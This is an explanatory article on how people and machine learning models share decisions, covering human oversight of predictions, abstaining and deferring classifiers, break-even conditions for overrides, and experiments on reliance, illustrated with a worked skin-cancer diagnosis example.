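# Human Decisions on Model Predictions and Models That Learn to Abstain

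## How people and models share a decision

People now use machine learning models in many decisions they used to make alone, such as whether to release a defendant before trial or whether a mole needs a biopsy. A *hybrid system* is a person and a model that together produce the decisions for one task. Under *human oversight*, the model predicts on every case, and a person reviews each prediction and either accepts it or overrides it with their own. In the other common arrangement, the model *abstains* on some cases, meaning it withholds its prediction, and those cases usually go to a person.

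Skin cancer diagnosis shows why people might share decisions with models. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 prospective studies of diagnosis from dermoscopic images, which are photographs taken through a magnifying skin lens. Dermatologists caught 78.6% of the melanomas (their sensitivity) and correctly cleared 75.3% of the other lesions (their specificity), while the models caught 80.9% and cleared 75.6%. Nine of the studies enrolled only preselected patients, so we can conclude at most that dermatologists and models performed about equally well.

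Average accuracy also hides differences between physicians and between tasks. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports a test of 652 physicians in which the best model chose the correct diagnosis from nine options 72.2% of the time. Physicians with less than a year of dermoscopy experience were correct 59.1% of the time, and those with more than ten years were correct 74.2% of the time. When the task was only to classify lesions as benign or malignant, the same model correctly identified 94% of the benign lesions, compared with 65% for the physicians, but the most experienced dermatologists missed the fewest cancers. A hybrid system that picks either the person's answer or the model's can be more accurate than both only if the two make mistakes on different images.

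### A classifier and its numbers

A dermatologist might work with a model that labels skin images as melanoma or benign. This example follows one in *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a 2026 survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues in *ACM Computing Surveys*. The figures for the dermatologist and the model are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

The model is a *classifier*, a function that takes an input (here an image) and returns one of a fixed set of labels. It is a specialised image network, which still seems the right tool for this job. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, Lynch (2026) tested a network from 2015 on 200 biopsy-proven lesions, after about twenty minutes of extra training on skin images. The network diagnosed 62% correctly, compared with 42% for each of the general-purpose models GPT-6 Astra and Claude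 Fable 5.1.

A classifier of this kind computes a probability for each label before it gives one. For a dark mole on a patient's forearm, the output might be 0.35 for melanoma and 0.65 for benign. Somebody has to choose a *threshold*, the probability at which the output leads to an action. This mole is labelled benign if the threshold for melanoma is 0.5, but melanoma if it is 0.3. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a study, PROVE-AI, whose investigators set the threshold in advance to catch 95% of melanomas. The model caught 92 of the 95 melanomas and also flagged about 318 of the 508 other lesions.

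A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a prediction was, and training adjusts the model until its average loss is small. The simplest version, the 0-1 loss, is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. If the model mislabels 120 of 1,000 images, its average 0-1 loss is 0.12, which is its error rate.

The 0-1 loss can mislead because it treats a missed melanoma and a needless biopsy as equally bad. Only about 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer in the UK turn out to be cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from NICE, the body that assesses treatments and devices for the National Health Service (NHS). A model that labelled every one of those referrals benign would have a 0-1 loss of only 0.06 but would be useless. Designers therefore often weight the errors. If a miss has a loss of 10 and a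 false alarm has a loss of 1, calling the forearm mole benign has an expected loss of 0.35 × 10 = 3.5, while calling it melanoma has an expected loss of 0.65 × 1 = 0.65. Melanoma is then the better label even though it is probably wrong. The calculations below use the 0-1 loss for simplicity.

A *confidence score* ranks cases by how likely the model is to be right. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses a common choice, the highest of the class probabilities. For the forearm mole, that is 0.65. A mole with a melanoma probability of 0.05 has a confidence score of 0.95, because the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to its being benign. An abstaining model also needs a threshold on this score. With a threshold of 0.80, it would not label the forearm mole.

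A confidence threshold reliably indicates how often the model is right only if the model has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among 100 images with a confidence score of 0.80, a calibrated model labels about 80 correctly. A model that labels only 65 correctly is overconfident, and a threshold of 0.80 lets through more errors than the clinic using it expects. Badly calibrated scores can still correctly rank the images by how likely each label is to be right. If they do, a clinic with enough past cases can fix the problem by moving the threshold.

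*Coverage* is the share of cases that the model answers itself. If 700 of the 1,000 images score 0.80 or more, coverage is 70%. Suppose the model mislabels 35 of those 700 (5%) and would have mislabelled 85 of the other 300 (28%). A higher threshold would usually lower the error rate on the answered images, but it would also leave more images for the dermatologist.

### One image, three arrangements

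Under human oversight, the dermatologist sees the image of the forearm mole along with the model's label, "benign". The dermatologist also knows that the mole grew over the summer and that the patient's father had melanoma, which the image can't show. Punzi and colleagues write the reviewer's choice to accept or override the label as a function of the case, the model's prediction and the reviewer's own expertise. The benefit of this oversight depends entirely on how well the reviewer can tell right labels from wrong ones. Reviewers sometimes accept wrong labels (over-reliance) and sometimes override right ones (under-reliance).

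If the model can abstain, it does so on the mole that scored 0.65, because the score is below 0.80, and the dermatologist gets the image without a label. A mole that scores 0.97 gets its label from the model, and the dermatologist never sees it. This rule doesn't depend on who the dermatologist is, so the model would abstain on the same 300 images whether a professor or a first-year trainee was going to read them.

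A system that *defers* passes a case to a human expert when it estimates that the expert is more likely than the model to be right. It uses past diagnoses and the biopsy results that followed to estimate how often this dermatologist is right on each kind of image. If the estimate for images like the forearm mole is 0.75, the mole goes to the dermatologist, because the model scores only 0.65. If the model also scores 0.65 on a blurred photograph but the estimate for the dermatologist is 0.55, the system keeps the case even though the model is unsure. An image on which the model scores 0.85 still goes to the dermatologist if their record on such images is 0.95.

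Clinics combine these arrangements in practice. DERM, a skin-lesion classifier from the London firm Skin Analytics, sorts lesions into seven types. If the label is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway. Otherwise, the images go to a dermatologist. About a quarter of lesions never enter the system, for example because they are covered by hair, on a palm or under a nail.

Clinics can run DERM alone or with a "second read" by a health professional. NICE reports that second readers at two NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals) overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM proposed. DERM had caught at least 96% of the cancers there, so most of the overturned discharges must have involved benign lesions. Still, NICE's assessors estimated that a second read could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. Whether finding the extra cancers justifies the extra appointments depends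 on the loss, and NICE left the question open until there is more evidence on dermatologists' workload.

Without the second read, DERM resembles an abstaining model, except that it sends cases to a person based on the label rather than a low confidence score. Uncertainty still has an indirect effect, because a lesion with features of several types gets the most severe of the candidate labels and so tends to go to a dermatologist. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises clinics to consider starting with a second read and to drop it once they have local confidence in the system, except for patients with black or brown skin, for whom there is less data. According to *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026), the NHS in South East England began introducing DERM in all 18 of its trusts in autumn 2026, with some patients discharged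 without a dermatologist seeing them. The company's modelling suggests that up to a third of urgent referrals could end that way.

### The system loss

One formula covers the arrangements in which either the model or the person answers. For a single case, Punzi and colleagues define the loss of the whole system as, in slightly simplified notation,

$$L_{\text{sys}} = \mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]\; L_M(f(x), y) \;+\; \mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\; L_H(h(x,z), y)$$

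Here *x* is the image and *y* is the true diagnosis. The model gives the label *f(x)* and the dermatologist gives *h(x, z)*, where *z* is whatever they know beyond the image. The gate *r* is 0 when the model answers and 1 when the person does. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement in its brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so only one loss counts for each case, either the model's loss *L_M* or the person's loss *L_H*.

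In the running case, the model alone makes 120 errors on 1,000 images. Suppose the dermatologist alone makes 110. If the gate sends the dermatologist the 300 images with the lowest confidence scores, the model makes 35 errors on the other 700. If the dermatologist gets 60 of the 300 wrong, the system makes 35 + 60 = 95 errors, fewer than either would make alone. That is 25 fewer than the model alone, or one error avoided for every 12 images the dermatologist reads. A clinic short of dermatologists may decide this takes too much of their time and can add a penalty for each reading to *L_H*.

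The gain is not guaranteed, because images that are hard for the model may be hard for people too. If the dermatologist gets 90 of the 300 wrong, the total is 125 errors, and the clinic would have made fewer by letting the model answer everything. Punzi and colleagues raise this concern about models that abstain without regard to who takes the case, and add that nobody has thoroughly investigated how much such models help in work with people.

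Two families of methods differ in what the designer uses for *L_H*. *Learning to reject* uses a fixed penalty for every case the model does not answer, so the formula does not depend on the dermatologist's skill. *Learning to defer* uses data on the dermatologist's actual answers. In both, training can change the model and the gate but not the person. Learning to defer also assumes that the dermatologist will do as well on the deferred images as in the records. The 0-1 loss is hard to minimise directly because it jumps between 0 and 1, so training uses a smooth substitute called a *surrogate loss*.

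The formula does not fit human oversight, because the reviewer looks at every case and seeing the label on the screen may change their answer.

### Three classes of hybrid system

Punzi and colleagues sort hybrid systems into three classes by how closely person and model work together: human oversight, learning to abstain, and learning together. Learning to abstain, the core of their survey, covers learning to reject (37 selected papers) and learning to defer (63). *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the survey, explains that oversight involves a machine step and a human step, one after the other, while abstention involves only one of them for any given case. In learning together, the person and the model exchange explanations and corrections over repeated rounds, and the model changes in response.

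The survey presents the weaknesses of human oversight as the reason to build models that abstain. People work more slowly than models, so they cannot check every prediction. Four other problems recur. The data drift away from what the model was trained on, and the model starts to make unpredictable errors. Poorly calibrated confidence leads people to trust predictions too much or too little. Some decisions depend on context the model can't access. Reviewers have biases, which limit how many predictions they can check well. According to the survey, abstention eases the first three problems by sorting cases automatically, and the last by saving people's attention for the cases where they add most.

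The point about attention is the most convincing, because a dermatologist with 300 images to read can give each one over three times as long as a dermatologist with 1,000. The other points are weaker. A model may be confidently wrong on images from a new camera, and then it will not abstain. Poor calibration hurts an abstaining model at least as much as it hurts a human reviewer, because the threshold is applied to the miscalibrated scores. The decision to abstain depends only on the image, so a family history of melanoma cannot trigger it. A dermatologist who reviews every prediction has a chance to catch a confident mistake, but under abstention the dermatologist never sees a mole that the model wrongly labels "benign" at 0.95. Punzi and colleagues concede part of this when they note that the machine still controls deferral and the person has no built-in way to call a case back.

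### Two meanings of "reject"

The original papers use "reject" in two senses. In the literature on oversight, a person rejects a model's prediction and substitutes their own. In the literature on abstention, the model rejects a prediction by withholding it. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call the component that does this the rejector, and a prediction counts as "accepted" when the rejector lets it through, without a person's involvement. Punzi and colleagues use both senses in one survey.

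Below, we say that people *override* and models *abstain*. A model *defers* when it abstains and passes the case to a human expert. We use "reject" only in established names such as "learning to reject". That field is also called selective classification or selective prediction, though some authors distinguish them. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), for example, uses "learning to reject" for methods that penalize each abstention and "selective prediction" for methods that set a target for coverage or the error rate.

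## Accepting or overriding a prediction

Under human oversight, the dermatologist decides on every image whether to keep the model's label. Punzi and colleagues write this choice as a function with two values. In the notation of the melanoma example, it is

$$o(x, \hat{y}, z) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{accept the label } \hat{y} \\ 1 & \text{override it} \end{cases}$$

Here *ŷ* is the model's label, *x* is again the image, and *z* is what only the dermatologist knows, such as the family history. Because the choice depends on *z*, the dermatologist may accept the label "benign" for one mole and override it for another that looks the same.

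The label is either right or wrong, and the person either accepts or overrides it, so each case has one of four outcomes.

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | Right acceptance | Over-reliance |
| Person overrides | Under-reliance | Right override |

Some researchers also record the answer people give before they see the model's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person starts with the right answer and then switches to the model's wrong one. A dermatologist who misses a melanoma on her own and then accepts the model's wrong answer over-relies by the definition in the table but not by this stricter one. We use the simpler definition, as does *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026).

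How often a person accepts a model's predictions does not determine how accurate the two are together. If a model is right two thirds of the time and a person accepts two thirds of its predictions, their combined accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, as *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out. It is 100% if the person overrides only the model's mistakes.

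### When review raises accuracy

Suppose there are only two classes, so that overriding a wrong label always gives the right one. The model is right on a share *a* of the cases. The person overrides a share *p* of its right predictions and a share *q* of its wrong ones. The accuracy of the team is then

$$A_{\text{team}} = a(1-p) + (1-a)\,q$$

The first term is the right predictions that the person leaves alone, and the second is the wrong ones that they correct. Subtracting *a* gives the change in accuracy, (1 − *a*)*q* − *ap*, which is positive only if

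$$\frac{q}{p} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

Suppose a model with 90% accuracy makes 1,000 predictions, and a reviewer overrides 5% of the 900 right ones and 40% of the 100 wrong ones. The reviewer has real skill, since they are eight times as likely to override a wrong prediction as a right one. But they correct 40 errors and introduce 45, so the team's accuracy is 89.5%, slightly lower than the model's alone. To improve on the model, the reviewer would have to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong prediction as a right one, because there are nine right predictions for every wrong one. This is the same as requiring more than half of their overrides to be right, and here only 40 of 85 are.

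The same reviewer would improve on a worse model, raising accuracy from 70% to 78.5%. If the model were right 99% of the time, review would raise accuracy only if *q/p* exceeded 99. Only 10 of the 1,000 predictions would be wrong, and a reviewer who caught 40% of them would correct 4, so review would help only if they overrode at most 3 of the 990 right ones. Even a reviewer who caught every error would lower accuracy by overriding more than about 1% of the right predictions. A clinic that upgrades its model may therefore find that review now lowers accuracy, although the reviewers work exactly as before.

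*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. In this theory, *q* is the hit rate and *p* is the false-alarm rate. The theory treats how well people can tell signal from noise and how much evidence they want before they act as separate factors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists factors that make errors harder to detect, including badly designed interfaces, too little time and lapses of attention.

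Reviewers who can't get better at spotting errors can still improve the team's accuracy by demanding more evidence before they override. Suppose the reviewer of the 90% model becomes stricter, so that *p* falls to 1% and *q* to 20%. The reviewer now corrects 20 errors, half as many as before, and introduces 9. The team scores 91.1%, which is higher than before.

Real reviewers can fall well short of the break-even point. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from a model that was right on exactly 75% of the listings. The participants overrode 27.7% of the right advice and 38.8% of the wrong advice. To beat the model, they needed to override wrong advice at more than 3 times the rate of right advice, but they did so at only 1.4 times the rate. They scored 63.9%, about 11 points below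 the model. The study excluded car dealers, who might have done better. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people trying to detect deception scored 76% with help from a model that scored 90%.

Reviewers this far below break-even become more accurate by accepting more advice, even if they get no better at spotting errors. In Mishra and colleagues' study, participants who saw separate assessments of each car's photographs and specifications, with explanations, scored 66.9%, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the overall advice. They overrode less of the right advice, but also less of the wrong advice (35.4%, compared with 43.8%).

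### More classes and unequal costs

With more than two classes, an override can replace one wrong answer with another. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) call an override a rescue if it turns a wrong answer into a right one and a regression if it does the reverse. The change in accuracy is rescues minus regressions, divided by the number of cases. They study automatic overrides of language models' answers to mathematics questions, but the same arithmetic applies to human overrides. In the break-even condition, *q* should therefore count only the overrides that give the right label. If the reviewer in the first example overrides 40 wrong labels but names the right disease for only 30 of them, the team scores 88.5%.

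Ma and Zhang also tested requiring more evidence for an override. In one method, the model wrote eight programs to solve each question, and their answer replaced the original one if enough of them agreed. Requiring five to agree produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases, while requiring six produced 2.59 rescues and no regressions. With other methods, however, stricter rules did not consistently raise the share of overrides that were rescues.

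When the two errors have unequal losses, the condition for overriding differs between labels. The bar becomes *a*/(1 − *a*) times the loss from a wrong override, divided by the loss that a right override avoids. Suppose, as before, that a missed melanoma has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. If 95% of the model's "benign" labels are right, the bar for overriding them falls from 19 to 1.9. The bar for overriding "melanoma" labels rises tenfold, because a wrong override means a missed cancer. The dermatologist should therefore override "benign" on a modest suspicion but "melanoma" only on strong evidence.

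This helps explain why a clinic might tolerate reviewers who override very often. Second readers at two NHS trusts overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. Suppose 99% of those discharges were right, and the readers overturned 45% of the right ones and caught every cancer. The second read would then be worthwhile only if a missed cancer were at least about 45 times as bad as a needless appointment, which may well be true for melanoma.

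### What the person can add

A person can outperform even the best possible model of the image, because the image doesn't contain all the relevant information. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who has cared for a patient for years. No amount of training on medical literature and records can give a model as much knowledge of that patient as the doctor has.

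If 35 of 100 moles that look like the forearm mole are melanomas, a model that uses only the image can do no better than label them all benign, which is right 65 times. Suppose 40 of the patients say their mole has grown recently, and 30 of those 40 moles are melanomas, compared with 5 of the other 60. A dermatologist who asks about growth and overrides the label whenever the answer is yes is right on 30 + 55 = 85 moles. They override 30 of the 35 wrong labels and 10 of the 65 right ones, so the ratio of the two rates is about 5.6, well above the bar of 1.9.

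People may also know that the data have changed. Punzi and colleagues distinguish odd single cases from data shift, which makes a model fail in consistent and predictable ways. The shift may affect only some of the cases, so it may not show in the model's overall accuracy. Suppose the 90% model is right on only 60% of the images from a new camera. The bar for those images is 1.5, so the reviewer with a ratio of 8, whose overrides lowered accuracy overall, would raise accuracy on them. The reviewer has to know which images came from the new camera, which is easy for someone who works in the clinic. People may also know something about the decision itself, such as whether it would be lawful or fair.

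Some evidence suggests that people use such knowledge at work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff screening calls to a child maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow a risk tool when its displayed score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

A person's knowledge adds nothing to a prediction that already reflects it, and the person may count it twice. For example, a physician who sees a worrying test result may treat a model's warning as separate evidence, even though the warning is based on the same test. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who always makes this mistake. The paper splits the effect of AI advice into the value of what the advice adds to the person's knowledge and a penalty for using it badly. If the person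 and the AI share little information, the advice helps. If they share a moderate amount, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a stronger AI makes up for the double counting. If they share a lot, either the person or the AI should decide alone.

In all three cases, the AI should eventually decide alone if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. The break-even condition supports the same conclusion, because it gets harder to meet as the model becomes more accurate. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that a gain from people and models working together also depends on how their errors correlate. On a range of forecasting benchmarks, current models did not meet the conditions for a gain, and prompting them to make different mistakes from people had little effect.

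### The no-free-lunch theorem

A clinic might look for a simple rule that makes review safe, such as going with whoever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that rules of this kind come with no guarantee. Their theorem covers tasks with two classes and two or more agents, human or machine, whose probabilities are all calibrated. A rule uses only these probabilities and chooses a label deterministically. They call a rule reliable if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent.

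The theorem states that every reliable rule always follows the same agent, except when another agent is completely certain. (If the favoured agent's probability is exactly 0.5, the rule may choose either label, as long as it always chooses the same one.) Therefore, neither averaging the probabilities nor following the more confident agent is reliable.

The table shows a small example built with the method of their proof. Two readers, A and B, each give the probability that a lesion is a melanoma. Both are calibrated. For instance, 12 of the 15 lesions that A scores 0.8 are melanomas. The last four columns show how many lesions each approach gets right.

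| Lesions | Truth | A | B | A alone | B alone | More confident reader | A, unless B is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Benign | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | Melanoma | 0.8 | 1.0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Melanoma | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Benign | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 12 | Melanoma | 1.0 | 0.8 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Melanoma | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
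| **34** | | | | **29** | **29** | **28** | **31** |

Each reader alone gets 29 of the 34 lesions right, but following the more confident reader or averaging the two probabilities gets only 28. Both methods fail on the six lesions that one reader scores 0.8 and the other 0.4. A score of 0.8 is correct on average, but none of these six is a melanoma. Calibration measures how often a reader is right overall, whereas combining the two readers' predictions requires knowing how often each is right *given the other's score*.

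Peng and colleagues turn this into a general method in their proof. If a rule sometimes contradicts B, they can construct cases, like those in the first three rows, on which the rule does worse than B and no better than A. If it also sometimes contradicts A, they can construct cases on which it does worse than A and no better than B. On the two sets of cases together, the rule does worse than both A and B.

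The exception for certainty is useful because a calibrated reader who gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is always right. The last column shows the result of following A unless B is certain, which is 31 lesions right, more than either reader gets alone. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the main responsibility and letting the other override only obvious mistakes. For example, a dermatologist might override the model when it has labelled a tattoo as a melanoma. Being 95% sure is not enough for the guarantee, and cases where people are truly certain may be rare.

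The theorem rules out a guarantee across all possible settings, some of which may never occur in a clinic, so it does not imply that any particular team will do badly. Peng and colleagues identify two conditions that make guarantees possible elsewhere. One is that the agents err independently, which nobody can ensure for a person and a model. The other is having data on how both perform on the same cases, and systems that learn to defer use such data. The theorem also does not cover a dermatologist who re-examines the image instead of just weighing two numbers.

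The result is also specific to the 0-1 loss. With squared error, the average of the agents' probabilities never does worse than the worst agent. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to tasks with more than two classes. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) obtains guarantees for a person and a model together, but for predicting a set of possible labels rather than a single label.

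### Recommendations as defaults

So far, overriding has had no downside for the reviewer unless the override was wrong. In practice, a mistake made against the model's advice may have worse consequences for the reviewer than the same mistake made in line with it. A manager whose new employee performs badly will find the hire easier to explain if the algorithm recommended it, and a doctor who overrides a recommendation may worry about a malpractice suit. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this difference and also gives a psychological motive: people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and they may measure both from the recommended action.

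In the model, a person chooses between a safe action, such as a biopsy, and a risky one, such as leaving a mole alone. A needless biopsy has a loss of *c*₁ and a missed melanoma has a loss of *c*₂. If the mistake went against the recommendation, the person suffers an extra loss of *d*₁ for a needless biopsy or *d*₂ for a missed melanoma. They choose the biopsy when the risk of melanoma, given everything they know, including the recommendation, is above a threshold. The example in the table uses *c*₁ = 1, *c*₂ = 10, *d*₁ = 1 and *d*₂ = 10.

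| Recommendation | Threshold for a biopsy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂) | 1/11 = 9.1% |
| Biopsy | *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *d*₂) | 1/21 = 4.8% |
| Leave alone | (*c*₁ + *d*₁) / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *d*₁) | 2/12 = 16.7% |

A recommendation thus gives the doctor useful information about the risk, but it also moves the threshold, which doesn't help. A doctor who puts the risk at 7% after taking the model's advice into account should leave the mole alone, but will do a biopsy if the model recommended one. At a risk of 12%, the doctor should do a biopsy, but won't if the model recommended leaving the mole alone. The two extra losses are often unequal. An unnecessary test may annoy an insurer, while a missed disease can lead to a lawsuit, so doctors may find it harder to override a recommendation to test than a recommendation not to.

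McLaughlin and Spiess prove that larger extra losses make people follow recommendations more often but never improve their decisions. When these losses are extremely large, people override only when they are sure. In some settings, any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none. These results assume that people otherwise weigh the evidence perfectly, so every override they are deterred from making would have been worthwhile on average. Participants in the used-car study, however, overrode correct advice too often, and some reluctance to override might have raised their scores.

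Showing a risk score instead of a recommendation may not solve the problem, because a doctor may read a high score as advice to test. McLaughlin and Spiess propose two changes to the algorithm's design. It can less often give the recommendation that people find harder to override. It can also give no recommendation when it is unsure, so that the doctor has no default to override. They prove that if withholding a recommendation adds no loss, some policy of this second kind does at least as well as either the person or the algorithm alone. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because they assume that both the designer and the doctor know how their information relates to the outcomes. Withholding a risk score discards information, but in their example it still improves decisions if the algorithm withholds only scores close to the threshold.

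## What experiments measure when people review predictions

Experimenters need to score the person alone, the model alone and the two together to find out whether review helps. Augmentation is the team's gain over the person alone, and synergy is its gain over whichever of the two is better alone. A team can show augmentation without synergy. If a dermatologist scores 75%, the model 85% and the two together 80%, the dermatologist has benefited, but the model alone would have been more accurate.

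This is also the usual result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but worse than the better of the two alone. The same team found this pattern in older experiments, mostly with other kinds of AI, in Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*

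| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, *g* (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Results behind it | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy, *g* (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Results behind it | 370 | 171 |

The unit is Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two average scores in standard deviations:

$$g = J \cdot \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{team}} - \bar{x}_{\text{baseline}}}{s}$$

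Here *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary, and *J* is a factor just below 1 that corrects for small-sample bias. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. For dermatologists whose scores have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, a *g* of 0.53 would be a gain of about 4 points, and a *g* of −0.35 would be a loss of about 3.

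The two figures for 2026 come from different sets of experiments, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and these may be unusual in other ways. The augmentation figure is probably somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when disappointing small studies stay unpublished. There is no clear sign of this in the synergy figure, which is smaller but still negative, at −0.20, without the eight most unusual experiments.

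The results behind these averages also differ greatly. In the 2026 analysis, chance in sampling participants accounted for less than 10% of the variation between results. A clinic therefore can't estimate its own likely gain from the average.

For a dermatologist who reviews a classifier's labels, the 2024 analysis is a better guide than the 2026 analysis, which excludes simple predictive models and shallow classifiers and pools gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality. In the 2024 analysis, about 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Synergy on the decision tasks was −0.27.

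### An automated review

AI agents did most of the work for the 2026 analysis. They repeatedly search for new papers on a schedule by following citations, then screen abstracts, read full texts and extract the numbers. By October 26, 2026, they had gone through 15,495 records and kept 420 papers.

To check their work, the researchers reviewed only 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from another company re-check 30 papers per stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full texts, and the re-check turned up no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. Finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about 10% of all papers. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that models from different companies may make the same mistakes. The agreement with the 2024 analysis, which people did by hand on almost entirely different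 studies, is therefore more reassuring than the audits.

### Who is better alone

In the 2024 analysis, synergy depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI did, the combination performed worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on several tasks. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds.

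| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The example is quite persuasive because the break-even threshold depends only on the model's accuracy, so it was the same for both tasks. The difference must therefore come from how well people told right predictions from wrong ones.

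In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found a large gain over people working alone only where the AI was stronger than the person. When people outperform the AI, synergy and augmentation are the same measure, because both compare the team with the person. It is therefore less clear with generative AI that skilled people gain much from a weaker assistant.

They also found more augmentation and more synergy when people and AI divided the work, for instance by taking different sub-tasks. The 2024 analysis had only four such results, too few to tell whether dividing the work made a difference. Abstention also divides the work, but by case, with the model handling some cases and people handling the rest.

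### Clinicians and biased predictions

An average over all cases can't show what people do when the model is wrong, so some experimenters choose the errors themselves. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues did this in a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA* (summarised in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read short case histories, chest X-rays and test results for patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

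In one experiment, clinicians first diagnosed two patients without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then diagnosed six more, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model deliberately given a systematic bias. The standard predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased ones lowered it by 11.3 points.

This is over-reliance even by the strict definition, because many of these clinicians would have reached the right diagnosis alone. If clinicians reacted the same way regardless of how many predictions were biased, the model would do net harm once more than about 20% of patients received biased predictions. In practice, clinicians who saw many odd predictions might grow suspicious, and they would pay closer attention to real patients than to written cases.

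### Algorithm aversion

The best-known experiments on under-reliance found that people refused help from a model that outperformed them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies, of which the first is typical. In that study, 361 people forecast how well business students had done, using data from the students' applications. In a practice round, some participants saw 15 forecasts from a statistical model along with the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own and learned the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

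People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Their average confidence in it was about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 among people who had not seen them, whereas seeing their own mistakes hardly changed their confidence in themselves. Yet people's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the studies that used this task. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model's forecasts and their own saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it.

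The effect was weaker on another task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. People's errors on this task were almost twice as large as the model's. Among people who had seen the model perform better, the effect was not statistically significant in a study of 410 people, but it was significant in a repeat with 1,036.

Participants had to choose one forecaster for all cases, which differs from deciding whether to override a single prediction. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) relaxed this condition in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They asked 288 people to forecast students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test and told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could replace 10 of the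 20 forecasts.

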